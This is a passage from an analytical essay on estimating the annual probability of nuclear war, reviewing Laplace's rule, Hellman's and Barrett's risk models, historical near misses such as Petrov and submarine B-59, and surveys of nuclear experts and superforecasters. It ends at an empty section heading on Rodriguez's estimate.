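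The world has changed since August 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons and so did not have to fear retaliation. Rethink Priorities regards this as the main reason to distrust the 1.4%. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) add that the United States invented the bomb during the war in which it used it, which cannot happen again. They also point out that the risk in any year depends on that year's politics, so an average over seven decades can't reflect a crisis in Ukraine.

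Leaving out 1945 gives a base rate of zero, which is implausible as an estimate of the risk. Martin Hellman of Stanford, for example, starts the era of nuclear deterrence in 1955 and counts no nuclear wars in the 66 years that followed.

### Laplace's rule and sixteen near misses

Statisticians have an old remedy for a count of zero. Under Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, an event that has happened s times in n trials has this chance of happening in the next trial:

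(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule follows from assuming, before looking at any data, that every value of the unknown chance between 0% and 100% is equally likely. For no wars in 66 years it gives 1/68, or 1.5% a year. This is close to the base rate that included 1945, but it depends heavily on the starting assumption. With no data, the rule gives a 50% chance of war in the first year. Another standard starting assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high chances, lowers the estimate to about 0.75% a year.

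Someone in the online discussion of Scoblic's 2022 critique tried to get more out of the rule by using near misses, meaning past accidents, false alarms or crises that might have led to nuclear use but did not. The commenter took a list of 16 near misses, counted the 69 years from 1953 to 2022, and applied the rule twice:

- The chance of a near miss in a given year is (16 + 1)/(69 + 2), or 24%.
- None of the 16 ended in a detonation, so the chance that the next one will is (0 + 1)/(16 + 2), or 5.6%.
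- Multiplying the two gives 1.3% a year.

The commenter wrote 5.8% instead of 5.6% and so arrived at 1.4%, a harmless slip. A more serious problem is that the number of near misses hardly affects the result. With 5 near misses on the list the answer would be 1.2%, and with 60 it would be 1.4%. A longer list makes near misses look more frequent but each one less dangerous, and the two effects almost cancel. The result is therefore roughly 1/71, which is what Laplace's rule gives for 69 years without a nuclear war even if near misses are ignored.

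The calculation also treats all 16 incidents as independent and equally dangerous, and allows at most one a year, although several happened in October 1962 alone. The commenter did not take the result literally either, and thought a figure ten times lower was reasonable for an ordinary year, because warning systems have improved and their operators can now learn from past false alarms. That tenfold reduction is a judgement, and it changes the estimate much more than the arithmetic does. Scoblic objected that the history of nuclear war is too short to validate any such model, and asked whether anyone had tested these methods on other rare events.

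### Hellman's chain of steps

Near misses are more informative if an analyst asks how far each one progressed towards disaster. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* illustrates this with Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accidents before July 2000. The crash that month had four steps: a tyre burst, a fuel tank ruptured, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. Concorde's tyres had already failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of these failures had punctured a tank. An analyst could have estimated the probabilities of the first two steps from Concorde's own record and those of the last two from fires on other aircraft.

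An initiating-event model applies the same idea to nuclear war. The analyst estimates how often an event occurs that could lead to war, then multiplies that rate by the conditional probability of each later step in the chain. A fault tree combines several chains. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of two events if both must happen together to cause a disaster, and adds the yearly rates of two chains if either would be enough.

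Hellman, a cryptographer, published such a model in 2008. In *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, which explains the model to Stanford University students, he says that a thorough analysis would need a large team with expertise in several fields. Working alone, he considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba. He found three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis: the United States' deployment of missiles in Turkey from 1961, which led to the crisis of 1962; President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again; and a later US plan for a missile-defence system in Eastern Europe.

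| Step | Hellman's estimate | Chance per year so far |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could start a Cuban crisis | 3 in 50 years | 6% |
| The event becomes a crisis | 1 in 3 | 2% |
| The crisis leads to nuclear use | 10–50% | 0.2–1% |
| Nuclear use leads to full-scale war | 10–50% | 0.02–0.5% |

The first two rows depend on which events Hellman chose to count, but their product does not. Three events in 50 years, one of which became a crisis, amount to one crisis in 50 years, or 2% a year, and a list of six events would have given the same result. Hellman later merged the two steps, reasoning that fewer inputs leave less room for error and unconscious bias. The only historical frequency in the model is therefore that of the Cuban missile crisis, which happened once.

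For the third row, Hellman described his own expertise as limited and relied on what Kennedy and his advisers had said. Kennedy put the odds at between one in three and even, and McNamara feared he would not live to see another Saturday. By contrast, Bundy put the odds at 1%, and Douglas Dillon, another adviser, recalled no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted Bundy and Dillon because neither knew in 1962 that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had short-range nuclear weapons to repel an invasion.

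Specialist knowledge entered the model at this point and made a large difference. With Bundy's 1% as the lower limit, the final range would have started at 0.002% a year instead of 0.02%. The discovery of the torpedoes is a good reason to think Bundy was overconfident, but a weaker reason to choose 10%. It also doesn't especially favour Kennedy's figure, since Kennedy didn't know about the torpedoes either.

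Hellman had even less evidence for the fourth row. He thought Kennedy had probably meant full-scale war already, in which case the last step is unnecessary and the range is 0.2–1%. He included the step anyway to avoid seeming alarmist. He calls the result a lower bound because wars can also start in places other than Cuba, but that is true only if his probabilities for the two steps based on judgment are not too high.

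His more recent estimate is simpler. A yearly risk of 10% is almost certainly too high, because the chance of getting through 66 such years without a war is about 1 in 1,000. A risk of 0.1% seems too low to him, because it would mean about a thousand years before a war became likely. At one major crisis every 66 years, that period would include about 15 crises like the one in 1962, and he expects that at least one would end in nuclear war. He therefore settles on about 1% a year, meaning anywhere from a third of a percent to 3%.

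The upper limit on the yearly risk is well supported, but the lower limit depends on how likely the Cuban Missile Crisis was to end in war. If each of 15 crises had the one-in-three chance of war that Kennedy estimated for 1962, the chance of all 15 ending peacefully would be only 0.2%. With Bundy's estimate of 1%, that chance would be 86%, and a yearly risk far below 0.1% would be quite possible.

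In October 2022, *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman 2022) compared the risk before the invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing it every year. With a six-chambered revolver, the risk rises from about 1.1% to 17% a year. The war continued for at least three more years without nuclear use, but this is only weak evidence against the estimate, because even at a 17% yearly risk, three years would pass without nuclear use more than half the time.

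### False alarms between the United States and Russia

A war could also begin without a crisis. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled a war in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is retaliation. They call this "inadvertent" war, using the word more narrowly than Posen or Jervis. All three worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research group that studies threats to civilisation. They relied for details of warning systems on specialists who had studied those systems in the 1980s and 1990s through interviews and unclassified documents.

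American officers handle a warning in three stages. When one sensor signals a possible attack, they call a Missile Display Conference to investigate it. If a different kind of sensor confirms the signal, as when a radar confirms a satellite's warning, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they become highly confident that an attack is under way, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president, who may have only minutes to decide whether to launch. For a false alarm to start a war this way, it has to pass every stage and the president has to order a launch, so Barrett and colleagues multiply the probabilities of these steps.

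The model then adds up the different routes to nuclear war. It includes the possibility that officers in a crisis could treat a signal from a single sensor as a serious warning if they can't explain it in time, and that a terrorist's nuclear bomb could look like an attack by the other country. It assumes that Russian procedures are roughly the same as American ones.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
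| Alarms at the first stage | 43 to 255 a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| Alarms at the second stage | 0 or 2 a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| US–Russian crisis | 0–6% a year, most likely 2% | Hellman's count of events |
| Nuclear terrorism | Varies widely | Lugar's survey of experts |
| A leader launches on a false alarm in calm times | 33% on average | A formula and one historical case |
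| A leader launches on a false alarm in a crisis | 50% on average | A formula and no cases |

Barrett and colleagues ran the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their ranges. The median result was a 0.9% chance of inadvertent war a year, and the middle 90% of results fell between 0.02% and 7%. A few very high results pulled the mean up to 2%.

The last two inputs in the table are the most questionable. For an event that had not happened in n opportunities, Barrett and colleagues used a probability distribution with an average of 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule again. They explain in a supplement that they found one suitable case for calm times. In 1995 Russian operators mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible missile from an American submarine, and the warning reached President Yeltsin, who did not launch. One opportunity and no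 launch gives an average of one in three. They had no cases for a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

These figures were chosen without knowledge of how Russian or American leaders behave, and they are probably too high. Barrett and colleagues accept that some of their inputs are likely too high, but they warn that the total could still be too low because the model leaves out many ways the system could fail. When they changed one assumption, so that no leader would ever believe an alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3%.

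The alarm counts are real measurements, but they were already thirty years old in 2013, because the American warning command stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s. When Barrett and colleagues assumed fewer alarms, the estimated risk fell by a smaller proportion than the number of alarms. Fewer past alarms mean less evidence that officers reliably stop them, so the model gave each remaining alarm a higher chance of reaching the president. This offset part of the reduction, and the same kind of cancellation made the 16 near misses irrelevant.

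Barrett and colleagues checked the model against the 37 years to 2012, which passed without an inadvertent war. That record is evidence against a yearly risk above 8%, so it excludes hardly any of their range. They also note that their median is close to Hellman's 1%, but they took their crisis rate from him, so the agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. Hellman's figure is also meant to cover every cause of a war between the two countries. If false alarms alone account for 0.9%, almost none of his 1% is left for deliberate escalation, which most nuclear scholars would find odd.

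The model is more useful for comparing policies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm, and the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If both took their forces off alert half the time, without the other side knowing when, the median would fall to 0.5%. If leaders are ten times less likely to launch than the model assumes, the risk with and without each policy would fall by about the same factor, so the comparison would still hold. This supports the National Academies committee's case for relative risks.

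### Sixty incidents and no probability

Five years later Baum and Barrett, now with Robert de Neufville, attempted a model of every route to nuclear war. It has 14 scenarios in two groups. In one group a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack and decides to strike first. In the other it wrongly believes that an attack has begun. The total yearly rate of nuclear war is:

λ = (λ_T × P_T) + (λ_F × P_F)

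Here λ_T is how often a threat arises that could provoke a deliberate first strike, and P_T is the chance that it does. λ_F is how often a state wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack, and P_F is the chance that it then launches.

Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 historical incidents to go with the model, including the Second World War, in what they believed was the largest such collection. The list is a poor measure of how often incidents happen, though it averages nearly one a year over about 73 years. They searched for some kinds of incident more thoroughly than others, and they expect they found more American cases because the United States is relatively open about its history.

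Baum and colleagues then declined to estimate the probability of nuclear war, because any estimate would require judging how close each incident came, and they did not think they could do that well. In their account, a state uses nuclear weapons when its inclination to do so rises above some threshold, and a near miss is a moment when the gap between them is small. Nobody can observe either level, so historians have to infer both from memoirs and documents. Baum and colleagues contrast a study arguing that many incidents came very close with a 2017 article by the French analyst Bruno Tertrais, who argues that none has come very close since 1945.

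The National Academies committee is similarly cautious about near misses. It would accept them as statistical data only after analysts have checked that they are still relevant, because governments may have since fixed the faults that caused them. Other faults may remain unnoticed.

### Luck or safeguards

Two incidents show why specialists can agree on most of the facts and still disagree about the danger.

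On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He had no proof, but he reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the system. US-Soviet relations were very bad because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket exhaust.

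Those who emphasise luck ask what another officer would have done. If Petrov had reported an attack, Soviet leaders who already feared an American first strike would have had minutes to respond. Those who emphasise safeguards reply that Petrov could not launch anything, that his report still had to pass through his superiors, and that ground radars would have shown no missiles. Barrett and colleagues place the incident at the level of a Threat Assessment Conference, one stage below the conference that involves the national leader. The main disagreement is about whether Petrov's superiors would have waited for the radars. Studying his decision cannot settle this, because he did not report an attack and they never had to choose.

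The other incident took place on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. The US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The crew had no radio contact, and the temperature on board had passed 49°C. According to one member of the crew, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

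Other accounts, which Baum and colleagues also cite, agree that Arkhipov calmed Savitsky down but deny that the submarine ever came close to firing. Hellman finds a 25% chance of use reasonable if the alarming version is true, because one of the two officers wanted to fire. This method is very rough, since the two officers are not a random sample. Averaged over the 69 years from 1953 to 2022, a 25% chance in this one incident contributes 0.36% a year to the risk of nuclear use, whereas a 1% chance would contribute about 0.01%.

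*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London think tank Chatham House, is the best-known argument that luck has helped prevent nuclear war. It challenges the common belief that the decades since 1945 prove deterrence works, describing 13 near misses since 1962 and concluding that the world has been lucky. According to the Taipei Times (2014), the report found that individuals had several times "saved the day", often by disobeying protocol. A later Chatham House paper (2022) repeated the point about individuals. Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the 2014 report, has since argued that people looking back on a crisis tend to mistake good luck for control.

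In the 1990s the political scientist Scott Sagan had made a related argument, that accidents, false alarms and unintended escalation could defeat deterrence even if leaders were rational. He was responding to Kenneth Waltz, who thought deterrence made the probability of nuclear war close to zero. Sagan's research also showed that safety measures can create new dangers. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airbase in Duluth, Minnesota, raised the alarm about an intruder, which was probably a bear. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and the crews of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off.

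In many of the accidents that Baum and colleagues list, officers found no other evidence of an attack and concluded that the alarm was false. Rethink Priorities considers this pattern very weak evidence that safeguards work. In 1960 an American radar system reported Soviet missiles with 99.9% certainty when it had detected the rising moon, and officers dismissed the warning because no other system confirmed it. In 1980 a faulty computer chip set off an alert, and bomber crews were preparing for take-off when officers dismissed it for lack of other evidence.

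The evidence that safeguards work is probably stronger for peacetime. The American records that Barrett and colleagues used contain 999 first-stage false alarms between 1977 and 1983. Only six reached the second stage and none reached the president, which luck alone does not explain.

These records are much less informative about a crisis. Checking a satellite against a radar works so well because the two are unlikely to fail at the same moment by chance. In a crisis, however, officers who already expect an attack may read both instruments as showing one, and commanders may relax the rules on confirmation. B-59 had no second sensor and no contact with Moscow, and Arkhipov, a senior officer of the flotilla, happened to be aboard. It is harder to credit safeguards with this outcome, unless one believes the accounts in which Savitsky never meant to fire.

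The 1961 bomber accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina, fits either interpretation. The aircraft broke up in the air, and one of its two hydrogen bombs completed three of its four arming steps before it hit the ground, but the last safeguard worked. A declassified American report nevertheless concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, and that the bomb was not safe enough for that kind of flight. Engineers would not usually consider a system sound after three of its four barriers had failed.

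### Missing cases

Any list of near misses leaves out those that governments have kept secret. In *Too Close for Comfort*, a short article about the Chatham House report he co-wrote, Aghlani says there are probably some such incidents, because nuclear states want to hide their launch policies and avoid embarrassment. Recent incidents are especially likely to still be secret, so a decline in known near misses since the Cold War is poor evidence that warning systems have become safer.

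The historical record is also subject to survivorship bias, because if a nuclear war had killed everybody, nobody would be here to count it. Baum and colleagues conclude that the true risk is higher than the historical frequency suggests.

If 1,000 worlds each faced a 1% yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills everybody, about 450 of them would still have people after 80 years. If another 1,000 worlds each faced a 0.1% yearly chance, about 920 would. Historians in every surviving world would see the same 80 years without such a war. If they reasoned only from what people in their position were bound to observe, they couldn't use that record to tell which group their world belonged to.

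Some philosophers reject this conclusion. They argue that because the safer group contains about twice as many surviving worlds, someone who finds themselves alive has some reason to think they live in that group. On this view, survival is evidence of a lower risk, and the ordinary calculation is correct. Which side is right depends on whether people should treat their own existence as evidence, which philosophers have not settled.

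The dispute affects Hellman's upper limit of 10% a year and the 8% that Barrett and colleagues used as a check, since both rely on the decades without a nuclear war. Both figures would be much weaker if most nuclear wars left no survivors. Few people who estimate the risk believe that, and 80,000 Hours' figures imply that such wars would be very rare. Almost any other nuclear war would leave people alive to record it. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore good evidence against a yearly risk of 10%, but we cannot use it to tell a risk of 1% from one of 0.1%.

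## Surveys of nuclear experts and superforecasters

The historical record is consistent with a wide range of risks, so researchers have also surveyed people who may know more than the record shows. They have run at least seven of these surveys since 1988, most of them small.

### What a good survey requires

In *Elicited Expert Knowledge*, a chapter of Scouras's book, the statistician Jane Booker explains how to question experts about a subject with little data. The experts should be recognized as such by their peers, and together they should represent the whole field, including its opposing camps. A panel drawn only from Washington, or only from opponents of nuclear weapons, would be unrepresentative.

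Researchers need to ask specific questions and should break hard ones into parts. Booker gives the example of a household budget, which most people estimate more accurately by adding up rent, groceries and other expenses than by guessing the total. Researchers also need to record why people answer as they do. In another of Booker's examples, two experts both think nuclear use is likely within ten years, but one expects terrorists to do it and thinks a war between states is unlikely, while the other believes the opposite. They would therefore recommend very different policies.

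To find this out, Booker would ideally have two interviewers meet each expert, one who knows the subject and one who knows elicitation. She considers a mailed questionnaire the worst method. She would also avoid asking for probabilities unless the expert works with them regularly. People find it hard to tell one in a million from one in ten million, and their 90% confidence ranges can be two or three times too narrow. She prefers odds, rankings and comparisons. Effective altruists can follow only part of this advice, because odds convert into a probability but rankings don't.

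Booker also doesn't think researchers should test nuclear experts and give more weight to those who do well. This works for weather forecasters because they soon learn whether they were right, but nobody gets such feedback about nuclear war. She would therefore weight experts equally, or show decision-makers the full spread of answers. Anyone who relies on superforecasters assumes she is wrong about this, because superforecasters' record comes mostly from questions resolved within six months.

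### Lugar's 85 experts

Senator Richard Lugar co-wrote the 1991 law under which the United States pays to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons, and he wanted such work to get more attention. For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), he sent questionnaires to 132 people whose opinions he respected. Eighty-five replied, some after Lugar telephoned them. They included Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, but also several journalists and the sociologist Amitai Etzioni. None thought their own country spent too much on non-proliferation, and 79% thought it spent too little.

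The best-known question was about the chance of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" within ten years. The 79 answers had a median of 20% and a mean of 29.2%. One person answered 0% and four answered 100%.

Booker uses this as her example of a badly specified question, because respondents had to imagine the attacker, the circumstances and even what counted as an attack. The attacker probably matters most. In a separate question, 79% of respondents thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out a nuclear attack. If a typical respondent attributed two-thirds of the 20% to terrorists, the chance of an attack by a state would be about 7% over ten years, or 0.7% a year instead of 2.2%. Even specialists who were estimating only the risk from terrorism disagreed widely at the time. The physicist David Albright put the chance of a terrorist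 nuclear detonation within ten years at less than 1%, and William Perry, a former defense secretary, put it at 50%.

People often say 50% when they mean "I don't know", and some respondents may have done so here. In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) noticed that about 13 people answered between 50% and 59%, but only one answered in the forties and one in the sixties. They suspect that many of the 13 said exactly 50%. If all 13 did, leaving them out would lower the mean from 29% to 25%.

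No nuclear attack followed. A writer at Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog for specialists, already thought that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid, and Booker and colleagues judge the respondents' predictions poor. That judgment is too harsh on the median respondent, because an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five. Respondents also gave medians of 20% for a major biological attack by terrorists within ten years, 15% for a chemical one and 40% for a radioactive "dirty bomb", and Booker and colleagues report that none of these happened either. If the four risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them for the decade was about one in three by these medians. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but the evidence for this is weak.

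Lugar said that his survey was not a scientific poll. Most later works that cite it leave out that caveat, according to Booker and colleagues. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) lists a 2005 paper that even presents the 29.2% as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States alone.

### Smaller polls and a tournament

The 2008 Global Catastrophic Risks Survey was an informal questionnaire that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave to people attending a conference at the university. It also covered engineered pandemics, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. The participants came from many fields, and most were answering about dangers they did not study. The median estimates were a 30% chance that nuclear wars would kill at least a million people by 2100, and a 10% chance that they would kill a billion. By Booker's standards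 this is hardly a survey of nuclear experts, though later researchers have often cited it as one.

In 2015 the Project for the Study of the 21st Century (PS21), a think tank, polled 50 national-security experts on the chance of a nuclear conflict that would kill more people than the Second World War, or about 80 million. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the poll's median as 5% over 25 years in one place but reports 6.8% by 2030 in another. The higher figure may be the mean. It implies more than twice the annual risk, since 5% over 25 years is 0.2% a year and 6.8% over 15 years is nearly 0.5%.

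The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was much more careful. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, where they saw each other's arguments and could revise their answers. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that made other people more accurate.

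The tournament counted a nuclear catastrophe only if nuclear weapons killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, including deaths from nuclear winter. Nuclear experts gave a median chance of 8% by 2100, and superforecasters gave 4%. There were only 12 or 13 nuclear experts (the institute's publications give different numbers). The 45 experts from other fields also gave a median of 8%, so the higher figure does not seem to have depended on knowing about nuclear weapons.

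Participants disagreed about which base rate to start from. Many used zero, because the bombs of 1945 killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years, and one team observed that such choices could change the answer tenfold or more. Those who gave higher forecasts tended to put more weight on near misses. They may also have anchored on earlier estimates listed in the question's background material. One of these was the Oxford conference's 10% chance of a billion deaths, an informal guess by non-specialists that could have influenced the specialists' answers fourteen years later.

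### The 2024 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with the Open Nuclear Network, a programme of PAX sapiens, on the largest survey so far, with funding from Open Philanthropy. Williams and colleagues began by interviewing experienced specialists, including James Acton, about what would change their assessment of the risk. They then emailed 514 specialists and advertised through professional networks. To get a range of opinion, they asked people to nominate two colleagues who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree.

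Of the 239 people who registered, 171 had enough experience, either five years in the field or two years and a relevant graduate degree. In the end, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters completed a survey on how a catastrophe might happen, and nearly all of them completed a second one on policies. The median expert spent about 7.5 hours on the two surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 13. The experts wrote 520,000 words to explain their answers, so Williams and colleagues met Booker's demand for recorded reasoning far better than Lugar had. But participants had to answer in probabilities, and nobody interviewed them as they worked through the questions.

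The sample has serious gaps. A quarter of the experts were born in the United States and 15% in Pakistan, but very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Williams and colleagues offered the survey only in English. Most of the experts worked at universities and think tanks, and few had served in government. The participants considered a conflict between Russia and NATO the most likely cause of a catastrophe, but hardly any had direct experience in Russia.

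The main question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median probability was 5% for experts, 1% for superforecasters and 10% for 401 members of the US public, whom the institute had originally recruited through Facebook advertisements. These medians correspond to about 0.25%, 0.05% and 0.5% a year. Alexander Sorg presented an article based on the study at a seminar in October 2025 and gave the same medians for experts and superforecasters, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025).

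The experts differed more among themselves than their median differed from the superforecasters' median. The middle half of their answers ran from 1% to 18.5%, or about 0.05% to 1% a year, a range at least as wide as the one consistent with the historical record. The median also doesn't reflect how high the top answers were. A quarter of the experts said 18.5% or more, and the quartiles together imply a mean of at least 6%. Someone calculating expected harm has a good reason to prefer the mean.

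| Survey | Event | Median | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar, 2005 | Any nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Nuclear wars kill 1 million by 2100 | 30% | 0.39% |
| PS21, 2015 | Nuclear war kills over 80 million within 25 years | 5% | 0.21% |
| Tournament, nuclear experts, 2022 | A tenth of humanity dies by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| Tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | A tenth of humanity dies by 2100 | 4% | 0.05% |
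| Williams and colleagues, experts, 2024 | 10 million die by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters, 2024 | 10 million die by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

The experts' yearly estimates fall as the death toll rises, as they should, although the groups surveyed differed so much that this could be luck. Superforecasters in 2022 gave about the same yearly chance of a war that kills 800 million people as superforecasters in 2024 gave of one that kills 10 million. Both estimates can be right only if nearly every war that kills 10 million people goes on to kill 800 million, or if the danger fell sharply between 2022 and 2024, and few people believe either. The two groups of superforecasters were not identical, but the mismatch is still a reason not to treat their medians as precise.

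### How participants thought a catastrophe would happen

Participants who gave high estimates cited tensions between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Some feared that disinformation would lead to escalation. Those who gave low estimates cited the decades without nuclear use and argued that deterrence still works because most leaders are rational and want to survive. They also thought safety mechanisms had improved. Several doubted that a nuclear war would kill 10 million people, since that would take a large exchange aimed at major cities.

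Experts spread the danger fairly evenly across regions. Those who did not specialise in the region concerned gave a median of 20% to Russia and NATO as the main cause of any catastrophe, 20% to the Korean peninsula, 15% to India and Pakistan, and 10% to China and the United States. The 15 experts who chose to answer questions on Korea gave it 28%, and it was the only region where specialists differed significantly from the other experts. The Korea specialists may know something the others don't, or they may find a Korean war easier to imagine.

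Participants also estimated the chance of various events by 2030 and how each would change their forecast of a catastrophe. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would roughly double the forecast risk, and a 5% chance of a conflict between Russia and the United States that kills more than 500 people in a year, which would triple it. The median participant's forecast would not change if the United States adopted a no-first-use policy or if submarines became easier to find. The submarine result is surprising because the theory of deterrence relies heavily on submarines' survival.

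One can check the headline figure by breaking the question into parts, as Booker advises. The median expert gave a 1% chance of a deliberate nuclear detonation by 2030, a 1.3% chance of an inadvertent one (in which a state wrongly believes it is under attack), and a 1% chance of an accidental one. The median expert would raise the 5% risk of catastrophe to 20% after a deliberate detonation and 15% after an inadvertent one, but leave it at 5% after an accident. Extending the three detonation rates to 2045 and multiplying each by the matching risk gives a total of about 1.6%, a third of the experts' direct estimate. The same calculation for superforecasters gives 0.13%, compared with their direct estimate of 1%.

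Multiplying medians is unreliable when answers vary this much, and some participants may expect the 2030s to be more dangerous than the 2020s. Even so, most participants probably didn't calculate their headline figure from the steps. Williams and colleagues also discarded at least one forecast from each of 50 of the 151 participants because it contradicted their other answers or their written reasons. A common mistake was to say that a catastrophe would become more likely both if an event happened and if it didn't.

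### Six policies

The second survey covered 23 policies. All participants assessed the six that were not specific to any one regional rivalry. They estimated how much each would reduce the risk of a catastrophe and how likely governments were to adopt it on a timetable that required a decision within about three years.

| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Adoption: experts | Adoption: superforecasters |
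|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications between all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Each state reviews its own risks of accidental or mistaken use | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Five major powers assess AI in nuclear command systems and pause high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the test-ban treaty | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| US president loses sole authority to order a launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
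| Treaty to stop producing weapons material | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |

The median expert thought all six policies together would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster expected a 42% cut. Both groups most wanted to fund the communications network and the reviews. Sceptics of the network noted that some states have ignored existing hotlines and might use a new one to spread false information. About a tenth of participants thought that ending the president's sole authority would increase the risk, because it could slow an American response and weaken deterrence. Williams and colleagues concede that their list favours restraint and leaves out most of the ways stronger arsenals might prevent war.

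A donation would save about ten times as many lives under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The median expert thought that giving $500 million to a non-profit would raise the chance of a communications network from 15% to 25%. Multiplying those 10 points by the 25% cut in risk from the network and the 5% chance of a catastrophe gives a reduction of 0.125 percentage points. If a catastrophe kills 10 million people, the donation would save an expected 12,500 lives at $40,000 each. The superforecasters' medians give 1,200 lives at about $417,000 each. Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because much larger wars probably account for most of the benefit and the survey did not ask about those separately. But the tenfold difference would remain unless the two groups also disagreed about how deadly such wars would be.

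### Why experts give higher figures

The survey offers little evidence that specialist knowledge explains the gap. Experts and superforecasters held similar views on whether deterrence is fragile and whether a nuclear strike would lead to retaliation. Experts with long careers gave much the same forecasts as newer ones. Superforecasters were also better than the experts at predicting what the median expert would say about a catastrophe, so they probably knew that experts were more worried when they gave their own lower figure.

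Selection may explain part of it. People who fear nuclear war are more likely to make a career of preventing it, and Booker warns that experts' hopes and interests can influence their answers. In the 2024 survey, experts at advocacy organisations tended to give higher figures and those in government lower ones, though there were too few respondents to rule out chance. Superforecasters are an unusual group too. Almost all who took part were men, and about half were born in the United States.

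The groups may also differ in how they handle small probabilities.

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons by 2030 | 25% | 30% |
| China invades Taiwan by 2030 | 25% | 19% |
| Russia–US conflict kills more than 500 in a year by 2030 | 5% | 1.8% |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Inadvertent detonation by 2030 | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Accidental detonation by 2030 | 1% | 0.05% |

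The two groups nearly agreed on the more likely events, but the experts' probability of an accidental detonation was twenty times higher than the superforecasters'. Someone who rarely works with probabilities may use 1% to mean "very unlikely" and not consider 0.05% at all. But the experts gave a deliberate detonation only twice the superforecasters' probability, and they thought it less likely than the superforecasters did that a state other than Iran would acquire nuclear weapons (1% against 5%).

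If this explanation is right, the experts' 5% partly reflects how they use numbers, and they may still understand nuclear weapons well. The superforecasters' low figures could also come from habit. They earned their reputation on short-range questions, where expecting little to change is often a good strategy, and this could lead them to underestimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened. Researchers could test the explanation for the experts' figure by asking half of the experts for odds, such as 1 in 20 or 1 in 2,000, and the other half for percentages. If the two halves gave very different answers, much of the gap between experts and superforecasters would reflect how the experts use numbers rather than their views on nuclear war.

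## Two effective-altruist reports on nuclear risk

The surveys and models give yearly figures from 0.05% to more than 2%, for events ranging from a single terrorist bomb to the death of a tenth of humanity. Donors who want one number have to combine these figures. Luisa Rodriguez did this for Rethink Priorities in 2019 and got 1.1% a year. Christian Ruhl did it for Founders Pledge in 2023 and got 0.986%. Ruhl consulted far more specialists than Rodriguez but used his estimate much less.

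### How Rodriguez reached 1.1% and 0.38%

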